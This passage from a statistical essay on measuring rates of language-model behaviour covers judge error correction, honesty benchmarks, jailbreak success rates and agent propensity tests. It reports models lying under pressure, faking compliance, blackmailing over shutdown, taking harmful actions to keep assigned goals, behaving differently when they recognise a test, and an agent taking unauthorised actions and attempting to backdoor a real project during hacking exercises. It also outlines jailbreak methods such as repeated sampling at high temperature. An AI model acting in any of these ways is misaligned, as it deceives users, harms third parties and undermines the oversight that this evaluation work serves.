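$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$. With the exact error rates from the example, the estimator turns 0.00109 back into 0.0001.

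Nobody knows the error rates exactly, and for a rare class the estimate is very sensitive to $f$. If the researcher takes $f$ to be 0.0009 when it is 0.001, the corrected probability is 2.1 in 10,000, about double the true value. If the researcher takes it to be 0.0011, the result is negative. A similar relative error in the sensitivity, taking $s$ to be 0.8 when it is 0.9, moves the answer only to 1.1 in 10,000. Measuring $f$ with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 100,000 hand-labelled harmless outputs, and the standard error of the corrected probability would still be slightly larger than the probability itself.

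Medical surveys have the same problem with much more common conditions. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent, tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By the paper's variance formula, about four fifths of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from just 32 uninfected people, so testing more women would hardly help. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) makes the same point with a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people, assuming that 5 percent tested positive. The test's specificity was somewhere between 96.5 and 100 percent. At its measured sensitivity of 82.1 percent, a specificity of 100 percent implies that 6.1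 percent had been infected, while a specificity of 96.5 percent implies 1.9 percent.

The formula gives no useful estimate when a judge flags nothing, because with $q = 0$ the result is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case for a judge monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions, and argues that a 0 percent rate cannot bound the true rate without human data. The human data are needed to find the judge's sensitivity. If people have found that the judge catches a fifth of the failures, zero flags do bound the true rate, and the upper bound is five times what it would be with a perfect judge.

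The error rates must also fit the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that $s - f$ for a judge marking answers to biology questions was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Researchers like to measure a judge's errors once and reuse them for every model because it saves labels, but in that test doing so produced a corrected comparison that confidently favoured the wrong model. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of what they are authorised to do, uses the uncorrected estimate for its main results and the corrected values only to show how much judge error might matter.

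For a rare class, it takes less work to have people read the flagged outputs. In a million outputs from the example, the judge flags about 1,090, of which 90 are truly harmful. Reading those 1,090 removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the harmful outputs the judge missed, so the resulting rate of 9 in 100,000 is a lower bound, equal to $sp$. The readers also have to notice the 90 harmful outputs among the 1,090. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) shows that people miss more cases when cases are scarce. In one of its experiments, where a tenth of the items were positive, individual labellers missed more than half of the positives. Pooling several people's judgments didn't fix this, because a majority vote misses any case that most people miss.

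### Honesty depends on what the model holds true

An honesty class needs more than the prompt and the output, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A test for lying must therefore find out what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built such a test from 1,500 examples. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where misstating the fact would be useful. The model answers the pressure prompt, and separately answers neutral questions about the fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions it also answers two related questions. A model judge then extracts the value that each answer asserts, and a program compares the values.

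If the neutral answers agree, they fix the model's belief $b$. Otherwise the model counts as having no belief on the matter. The test for lying is then

$$t(x, y, b) = 1 \ \text{ if } y \text{ asserts a value other than } b.$$

Suppose a model under pressure falsely writes that the poverty rate was 4 percent. The reply is a lie if the model's neutral answers put the rate at 11 percent, but an honest mistake if they also put it at 4 percent. The same words after the same prompt can therefore belong to the class of lies for one model and not for another.

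Accuracy instead compares $b$ with the truth, and MASK gives it as 11.4 percent. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Benchmarks of factual knowledge are therefore poor evidence about lying, though some developers had presented them as measures of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports accuracy and honesty separately. Under pressure, the model was less honest than other recent Claude models, more often going along with system prompts that asked it to assert low-harm falsehoods. It declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

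The scores in the 2025 paper are out of date. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 percent of examples, while *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives MASK honesty rates between 89.1 and 95.4 percent for three newer Claude models. The method has held up better, but it has weaknesses. On 150 examples, the automatic labels agreed with hand labels 86.4 percent of the time. The benchmark also infers a model's belief from sampled answers. A model that gives one answer to the neutral question 80 percent of the time will give it three times in a row only 51 percent of the time, so the same reply might count as a lie on one run of the benchmark but not on the next.

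Later papers draw the boundary of lying differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a default belief as the answer a model gives in all of five samples as an ordinary helpful assistant, and drops every question on which that answer is wrong. This makes the remaining cases clearer but excludes lies about things the model is mistaken about. The rubric in *Did you lie?* (2026) explicitly includes such lies, so even a true statement counts as a lie if the assistant believed it was false.

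*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares MASK's labels with those of a model judge that read the whole conversation, and finds low agreement. The judge often found lies in conversations that MASK had labelled honest, and when the authors read these conversations, they frequently agreed with the judge. MASK checks one proposition per example, so a model can tell the truth about that proposition and lie about something else. The authors think this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how prone different models are to lying than for deciding whether a given reply is a lie. But comparisons between models also depend on the kind of dishonesty measured. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measures how often models fake compliance with harmful requests by writing something that sounds dangerous but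 isn't. This rate had no significant correlation with the MASK lie rate (−0.27), but the reported significance level implies a sample of only about nine models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

### Refusals, unclear answers and empty ones

MASK has a third outcome besides honest and lying. The model may evade the question under pressure, or have no consistent belief to contradict. A researcher can report lies as a share of all outputs or as a share of the clear ones, and the choice can reverse a ranking:

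| Model | Lies | Honest | Neither | Lies among clear outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

The small Llama model lies half as often as Claude, largely because it seldom gives a clear answer that contradicts or matches a settled belief. When it does give one, it lies more often than Claude. The first column is more useful for estimating how many false statements a deployed model will make. The last column is closer to what people mean by a disposition to lie, but it can mislead badly, because a model that evades 999 times in 1,000 and lies once has a lie rate of 100 percent among clear outputs.

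The remedy is to report how often the model makes a clear choice and how often a clear choice is harmful, the two factors of the product rule from the first section. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* does so with a judge that sorts each output into harmful resolution, refusal or neither. The experiments put the open model Qwen2.5-32B in 94 situations where it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. The harmful rate was 0.478 when the model described its next step in a sentence and 0.738 when it had to act by calling a software tool. Slightly fewer of the tool calls were clear choices (0.869 against 0.917), but a much larger share of the clear ones were harmful (0.849 against 0.521).

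In a version where the model had to work out the conflict by reading a mailbox, only 2.8 percent of runs ended harmfully. This is weak evidence of restraint, because 84 percent of runs reached neither outcome. Among the 16 percent that did reach one, about one in six was harmful. The 2.8 percent figure also depends heavily on the judge, which agreed with one of the authors on 25 of 30 runs. Nobody knows how many of the five disagreements were false alarms, but a false-positive rate of 1 percent would account for about a third of the runs judged harmful.

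The product rule holds exactly for a single prompt. It fails if a researcher averages each factor over many prompts and then multiplies the averages, and the size of the error depends on how much the prompts differ. The prompts in MASK differ a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 percent of examples in one run, and on 42.1 percent of them at least once in ten runs. If every example had the same 26.6 percent chance of a lie, the second figure would be about 95 percent, so the lies must cluster on certain prompts.

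Take two prompts, equally common. On the first, the model makes a clear choice 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent of those choices are harmful. On the second, it makes a clear choice 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of those are harmful. Each prompt has a harmful rate of 0.09, so the average is 0.09. But the average of each factor is 0.5, and their product is 0.25, nearly three times too high. In general, for factors $C$ and $H$ that vary from prompt to prompt,

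$$\mathbb{E}[C\,H] = \mathbb{E}[C]\;\mathbb{E}[H] + \mathrm{Cov}(C, H),$$

so the product of averages is right only when the two factors are uncorrelated across prompts. Here the model is most harmful where it is least often clear, and the covariance is −0.16.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions* avoids the error by pooling the outputs from all prompts before taking the harmful share of the clear ones. In the example that share is 0.18, and 0.5 × 0.18 gives 0.09 again. The pooled share gives more weight to prompts that produce more clear choices, so it describes a typical clear output, while the plain average of 0.5 describes a typical prompt. The plain average also has no value to use for a prompt that never produces a clear choice. An earlier study of models' moral choices, which the paper describes, entered one half in such cases, so a model that never answers looks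 the same as one that chooses each option half the time.

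## The prompts and settings on which a stated probability depends

A class probability applies to one prompt under fixed settings, but people usually want to know how the model behaves in general. Small changes to the prompt or settings can change the probability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* (2026) that the phrasing of a user's input changes how sycophantic a model is, and that a higher cap on an agent's computing budget changes how capable it appears. Anyone who claims that a model answers harmfully 1 percent of the time therefore has to name the settings and explain how they combined many prompts into one number.

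### Four ways to combine prompts

Let $\phi$ stand for the settings, and let $p(x) = P(A_x \mid x, \phi)$ be the class probability for the prompt $x$. Let $D$ be the prompt distribution, the population of prompts with their frequencies, and let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be a random sample of $n$ prompts from it. The average rate is the chance that a random use of the model produces an output in the class:

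$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,p(x)\,].$$

The worst probability among the $n$ prompts is

$$M_n = \max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i).$$

It can only rise as $n$ grows, so a worst case means little unless the evaluator also gives $n$. Someone who searches for bad prompts will usually find a higher value than a random sample contains. The share of prompts above a threshold $t$ is

$$S(t) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,p(x) > t\,],$$

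and the chance of at least one case when the model runs once on each of the $n$ prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

If every use brings a new random prompt, this chance averages $1 - (1-\mu)^n$, so it depends only on the average rate.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but very different risks. For example, one model might fail one time in 1,000 on each prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others.

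| | Even model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worst probability among 1,000 random prompts | 0.1% | 100% if the sample includes a bad prompt (a 63% chance), otherwise 0% |
| Share of prompts with a probability above 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| At least one failure in 1,000 uses, with a new prompt each time | 63% | 63% |
| At least one failure in 1,000 uses of one random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |

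Someone who knows a bad prompt can make the concentrated model fail every time, whereas the even model fails about once in 1,000 tries on any prompt. The concentrated model is far safer for a person who asks one ordinary question over and over. A developer who finds the bad prompts can block them, but filtering prompts would not lower the even model's failure rate.

A test that draws one output per random prompt can't distinguish these models, because the number of failures has the same distribution for both. Rerunning the prompts that failed does distinguish them, because the concentrated model fails on those prompts again and the even model almost never does.

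At an average rate of one in a million, a million uses produce one case on average. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one case is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

If a model fails on average once in a million uses, a million independent uses have a 37 percent chance of no failures, a 37 percent chance of exactly one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more. If the uses are not independent, the average is still one failure, but the chance of at least one may not be 63 percent. Suppose the million uses consist of 1,000 random prompts, each sent 1,000 times, and the model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1 percent, but if one of the 1,000 prompts is bad, the model fails 1,000 times.

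### When two published rates can be compared

Much of the published evidence on harmful outputs consists of attack success rates, each the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together make comparing such rates meaningful. The quantities the rates estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its quantity (measurement validity). They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

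A 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat reported that an attack called generation exploitation succeeded on 89 percent of requests and a rival called GCG on 31 percent, but the two attacks got different numbers of tries. GCG adds optimised characters to the request, and the study sampled one output per request. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. The study sampled eight outputs under each of 49 settings, used a classifier to pick the most harmful-looking of the 392, and counted the request as a success if that output was harmful. If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The 31 percent is therefore close to an average rate per try, while the 89 percent is close to the chance of at least one harmful output in 392 tries.

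Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 outputs per request under every setting. The average rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful output in 49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the probability for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more. When every request gets many tries, spreading the probability more evenly leads to more requests with at least one harmful output at the same average rate, as in the last row of the table above.

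Repeated tries can therefore match elaborate attacks. In an earlier evaluation of 17 attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 plain requests with one output each succeeded 31 percent of the time, and the best attack, which had about 50 tries, succeeded 88 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2 and got at least one harmful output for 83 percent of them. They used a different judge, so the 83 and 88 percent are only roughly comparable, but most of the other attacks in the earlier evaluation scored below 60 percent.

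Even when two rates are meant to estimate the same quantity, the measurements can be wrong. Those 160 requests, which were supposed to break the usage policies of AI companies, include one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category on political activity, where the best attack succeeded over 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten. A judge's errors can also distort the comparison, as they did for Llama-2 and Llama-3 in the previous section. This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each of two models gives rates of 46 and 60 percent, though both true rates are 50 percent.

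These problems also arise within a single benchmark. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how a benchmark's conclusions change with the number of attempts and how they are combined.

Some published figures are counts rather than rates. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet during simulated hacking exercises, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", because AISI's report does not establish that the models faced matching conditions. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. That rate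 comes from hacking exercises with open internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it doesn't carry over to ordinary users.

### Pressure and tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured how much the circumstances of a task can change a rate. It put models to work as agents in 979 simulated scenarios and combined each with six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to the agent's own survival. The agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool. Its instructions say that either would finish the task, but they also describe the damage the harmful tool would do and forbid its use. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. It then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people.

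A scenario counts as a failure if the agent calls the harmful tool at any point. The score averages the failure rate over four domains, which are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or preserving itself):

$$\text{PropensityScore} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{d=1}^{4} \frac{\text{failed scenarios in domain } d}{\text{all scenarios in domain } d}.$$

Without pressure, the failure rate was about 2.2 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 57.8 percent for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Under the full sequence of messages, it averaged 46.9 percent across all models and reached 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models all date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how much circumstances can matter than of how current models behave.

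The rise comes partly from the agent having more chances to fail. Without pressure it has one round of at most 12 turns, and with pressure it has up to 13 such rounds. If pressure had no effect and a model had an independent 2.2 percent chance of failing in each round, it would fail at least once in $1 - 0.978^{13}$, or 25 percent, of scenarios. The rounds are not independent, since the agent sees its earlier refusals. Sehwag and colleagues also found that many failures came immediately after the pressure began, which repetition alone would not explain. Still, a control group that received 12 neutral messages would have isolated the effect of pressure better.

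The experiment on tool names avoids this problem because the number of chances is the same in both versions. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, although the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. When asked, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99 percent of the time on average, but they still used them. How often a model calls an action unsafe is therefore poor evidence of how often the model will take that action.

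None of these scores is a rate in use. Divide real uses into kinds of situation, and let $w_j$ be the share of uses of kind $j$ and $\mu_j$ the average rate in that kind. Then

$$\mu_{\text{use}} = \sum_j w_j \, \mu_j.$$

A scenario test estimates one $\mu_j$ but not $w_j$. If a model takes the harmful route in 80 percent of runs of a scenario, and such a situation comes up in one in ten million real uses, the scenario adds 8 in 100 million to the average. PropensityBench gives its four domains equal weight, which is a reasonable convention for comparing models, but nobody knows how often agents face such choices in real use.

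People on both sides of a 2025 dispute about such tests tended to leave out the weight given to each scenario. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to emails revealing that a user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models tried blackmail. The researchers had set out to get this result and had closed off other options one by one. Critics called such results cherry-picked, while the researchers said the results showed what a model can do under specific circumstances. A high rate in an artificial scenario is compatible with both views, because the rate does not show how much weight the scenario should get. AISI's criticism that many of these studies had no control conditions is harder to answer, because without a control nobody can tell which feature of the scenario raised the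 rate.

### When the model recognises the test

A test can also differ from real use because the model notices that it is a test. Let $R$ be the event that the model takes its situation to be a test. The measured rate then mixes two others:

$$P(A \mid \text{test}) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + \big(1 - P(R)\big)\,P(A \mid \text{not } R).$$

If a model recognises that it is being tested in 90 percent of runs, and fails 0.1 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the rest, its measured failure rate is about 0.6 percent. In real use, if it never suspects a test and otherwise behaves the same way, it would fail 5 percent of the time. Both rates are correct class probabilities, but for different conditions.

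Agents can find many clues that they are being tested. In another experiment on AISI's list, the open-source agent OpenClaw, running inside a sealed-off test environment, worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators despite countermeasures. Evaluators try to remove such clues by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup that the models under test couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment data. In later tests, in April 2026, UK AISI still could not rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

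A model that believes it is in a simulation may also do things it would not do to real people, which can raise the measured rate. This was an obvious defence of Mythos 5 after the hacking exercises, and AISI tested it by replaying the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI repeatedly edited the summary of events that the model worked from to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. The model never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing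 that a target was real.

These results weaken the defence considerably, because correcting the belief should have reduced the attacks if the belief had been driving them. The results also make the formula above harder to use, because an evaluator can sort runs only by what the model writes about its situation, and that may be an excuse for the action instead of its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies and advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

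Anthropic's replays show how much a rate depends on where a run starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began its attack on a software project in 83 percent of replays from one point in the original transcript, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent is a probability given everything up to that point, so it can be higher than the 21 percent of full runs that included any unauthorised action. Starting every model from the same text makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the replays don't measure how often the other models would have reached that point on their own.

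Newer models behaved better in these tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the tests more often. The improvement should carry over to real use at least in part if it came from training, but may not carry over at all if it came from recognizing the tests.

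### A trait in place of a rate

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who objected to benchmark averages because they change with the mix of situations, propose to estimate a trait of the model and work out its chance of success on each task from that. Their formula extends one from educational testing, in which a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

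Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question, at which the chance is one half, and $a$ determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. For a trait such as risk aversion, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Success is likely when $\theta$ lies in the band between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{u - l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1.$$

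The first factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the trait, and the second when it has too much. The denominator makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to failure, so the band is narrow, but a model that prefers blue should still succeed every time. The adjusted slope $a'$ is steeper for narrow bands and keeps the chance at the limits near one half. For a band of width 1 with $a = 1$, the adjustment lowers the chance at the limits from 94 percent to 52 percent.

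For the first section's choice between three gambles, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion. With $a = 1$, the formula gives a 100 percent chance of success at $\theta = -1$, 54 percent at 1, 17 percent at 2 and 4 percent at 3.

To estimate $\theta$, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four traits: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned the limits of each question according to a written rubric. If $y_i$ is 1 when the model gets question $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the $\theta$ that maximises

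$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \big[\, y_i \log P_i(\theta) + (1 - y_i) \log\big(1 - P_i(\theta)\big) \big].$$

They then used system prompts to instruct twelve models to show each trait at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and checked whether the estimates tracked those levels. The correlation was 0.9 or more in most cases, but it was low in a few, such as 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron on introversion. A low correlation could mean that the model resisted the instruction or couldn't follow it. One estimate was −13.7 with an uncertainty of 393, so the answers did not determine the trait.

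This method yields predictions for prompts nobody has tried, whereas an average rate applies to a new prompt only if the prompt comes from the same distribution. With a trait, a researcher can have a model annotate the new prompt's band and compute the chance of success from the formula. The evidence that this works is positive but modest. On six existing benchmarks not designed to measure such traits, adding the trait annotations to annotations of the abilities each question requires improved predictions of which answers would be right. The probability that the predictor ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one (random ranking would give 0.5) rose by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain. When the predictor had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could be due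 to chance. The predictor was a general-purpose machine-learning method that used the annotations directly, so its success supports the annotations more than the logistic formula.

The trait also depends on the settings. A system prompt alone moved most estimates across much of the scale, so an estimate of $\theta$ should be reported with the system prompt used, just as a rate should. The formula predicts success or failure on a task, so someone interested in harmful outputs has to write questions on which failing means doing harm.

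The formula cannot reliably predict the rate of rare failures, because the data do not determine $\theta$ precisely enough. In the example with the three gambles, moving $\theta$ by 0.1 from the middle of the band raises the predicted failure rate from zero to about 1 in 1,000. To predict a failure rate of one in a million, a researcher would have to know that $\theta$ lies about 0.003 from the middle, which is far more precise than 250 questions allow, and trust the curve's exact shape there. Evaluators who need a number for rare harms still have to estimate the class probability itself.

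## Estimating a class probability by repeated sampling

The most direct way to estimate a class probability is to run the model many times and count how many outputs fall in the class. The evaluator fixes the model, prompt and settings, draws $k$ outputs independently, and has a judge label each one. If $c$ fall in the class, the estimate is $\hat p = c/k$. Another $k$ outputs could give a different count, so the estimate needs an interval. The intervals below account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the judge's labels.

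### The standard error

Let $Z_i$ be 1 if output $i$ falls in the class and 0 if it doesn't. Its mean is the class probability $p$, and because $Z_i^2 = Z_i$, its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent draws add, so the count $c$ has variance $kp(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, and the square root is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

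The true probability $p$ is unknown, so evaluators use the estimate $\hat p$ in its place to calculate the standard error. If 10 of 10,000 sampled outputs are in the class, the estimate is 0.001 and its standard error is about 0.00032. The textbook 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 0.0004 to 0.0016.

For a rare class, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{c}$ of the estimate, where $c$ is the number of sampled outputs in the class. For a given $c$, the total number of outputs hardly affects this relative error, which is about 32 percent for ten cases and 10 percent for a hundred. If the class probability is one in a million, it takes 100 million outputs on average to collect a hundred cases.

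The textbook interval is also unreliable when there are few cases. With one case in 10,000 samples its lower end is negative, and with no cases its width is zero, which wrongly implies it is certain that the model never produces such an output.

### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, avoids both problems by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the class probability at which a count as low as the observed one would come up only 2.5 percent of the time. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the one at which a count as high as the observed one would come up only 2.5 percent of the time:

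$$\sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{k}{i} p_U^i (1-p_U)^{k-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=c}^{k} \binom{k}{i} p_L^i (1-p_L)^{k-i} = 0.025.$$

If the true probability is above $p_U$, the evaluator has drawn an unusually low count, and by construction that happens at most 2.5 percent of the time. The same goes for the other end, so the interval misses the truth in at most 5 percent of experiments. Most statistical software solves the equations with quantiles of the beta distribution. If $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, then

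$$p_L = B(0.025;\, c,\, k-c+1), \qquad p_U = B(0.975;\, c+1,\, k-c).$$

For 10 cases in 10,000, this gives an interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018, which extends further above the estimate than below it. The upper end is almost four times the lower. For one case in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, and the upper end is about 220 times the lower.

### When no case turns up

With no cases there is only an upper limit to find, so all of the 5 percent can go to it. The chance of $k$ outputs without a case is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

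$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No case in 3,000 outputs supports a bound of about one in 1,000, and nothing tighter at that confidence. A model with a true rate of one in 3,000 would produce a clean run of that length 37 percent of the time. To support a bound of one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million clean outputs for a single prompt. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 billion tokens for the model to write and the judge to read.

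Other confidence levels need other constants, such as 4.6 for 99 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on small medical trials, recommends the general formula because researchers in early trials may not want the conventional 95 percent. Medical researchers have relied on these bounds for decades because trials of new drugs often find no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result doesn't show that the drug has none, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a language model, the corresponding question is how often the judge misses outputs that belong to the class.

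The bound also assumes that the evaluator chose $k$ in advance and reports the result whatever it is. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 outputs will be clean, with none from the class, about 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who runs up to 20 such batches and reports the first clean one will find one to report about 64 percent of the time.

### Many outputs from few prompts

The estimates so far are for a single prompt. Evaluators usually want the average rate over a distribution of prompts. They often sample $k$ outputs from each of $n$ prompts and treat the $nk$ labels as independent. But labels from the same prompt share that prompt's class probability, so they are much weaker evidence about other prompts than independent labels would be.

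Suppose an evaluator tests the concentrated model from the previous section, which always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, by drawing 100 random prompts and sampling each 100 times. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the 100 prompts is a bad one. All 10,000 outputs are then clean, and applying the rule of three to them gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is below the true average of 10 in 10,000. So a procedure that should be wrong 5 percent of the time is wrong 90 percent of the time. A bound that holds for any model must be based on the number of prompts, and 100 clean prompts give an upper bound of only 3 percent.

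Most models lie somewhere between the even and the concentrated one, and a variance calculation shows where. Let $p(x)$ be the class probability for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ its average over the prompt distribution. The variance between prompts, $V_b$, and the average variance within a prompt, $V_w$, are

$$V_b = \mathrm{Var}[\,p(x)\,], \qquad V_w = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,],$$

and they add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. The estimated average from $n$ random prompts with $k$ outputs each has variance

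$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{k}\right) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nk}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}.$$

Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second term in the first bracket. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 for the even model and 1 for the concentrated one. An analysis that pools all the labels understates the variance by the last factor.

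Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these quantities for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. The median $\rho$ was 0.744, so the 495 runs of a typical model carried about as much information on new problems as 125 independent ones. For performance on new problems, intervals from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. For performance on only those 99 problems, the variance is $V_w/(nk)$, and the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary.

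Refusals can be at least as polarised. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark on writing rhetorical fallacies, gave each model 1,200 combinations of claim and instruction, five times each. GPT-5.5 refused all five times in 48.4 percent of the combinations and never refused in 44.1 percent. If every combination had a 50 percent chance of refusal, only about 6 percent would have been unanimous. Other behaviours can vary more between samples of the same prompt. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller's *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) sampled 100 outputs from each of 12 models on each of 10 creativity prompts. The prompt explained 36 percent of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling explained 11 percent. For the number of ideas produced, the figures were 4 percent and 34 percent. An evaluator therefore can't carry $\rho$ over from one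 behaviour to another.

The prompts may not be independent either. A set of 1,000 harmful requests made by rewording 100 originals provides closer to 100 independent pieces of evidence than 1,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction to the standard error for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

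### Dividing a budget

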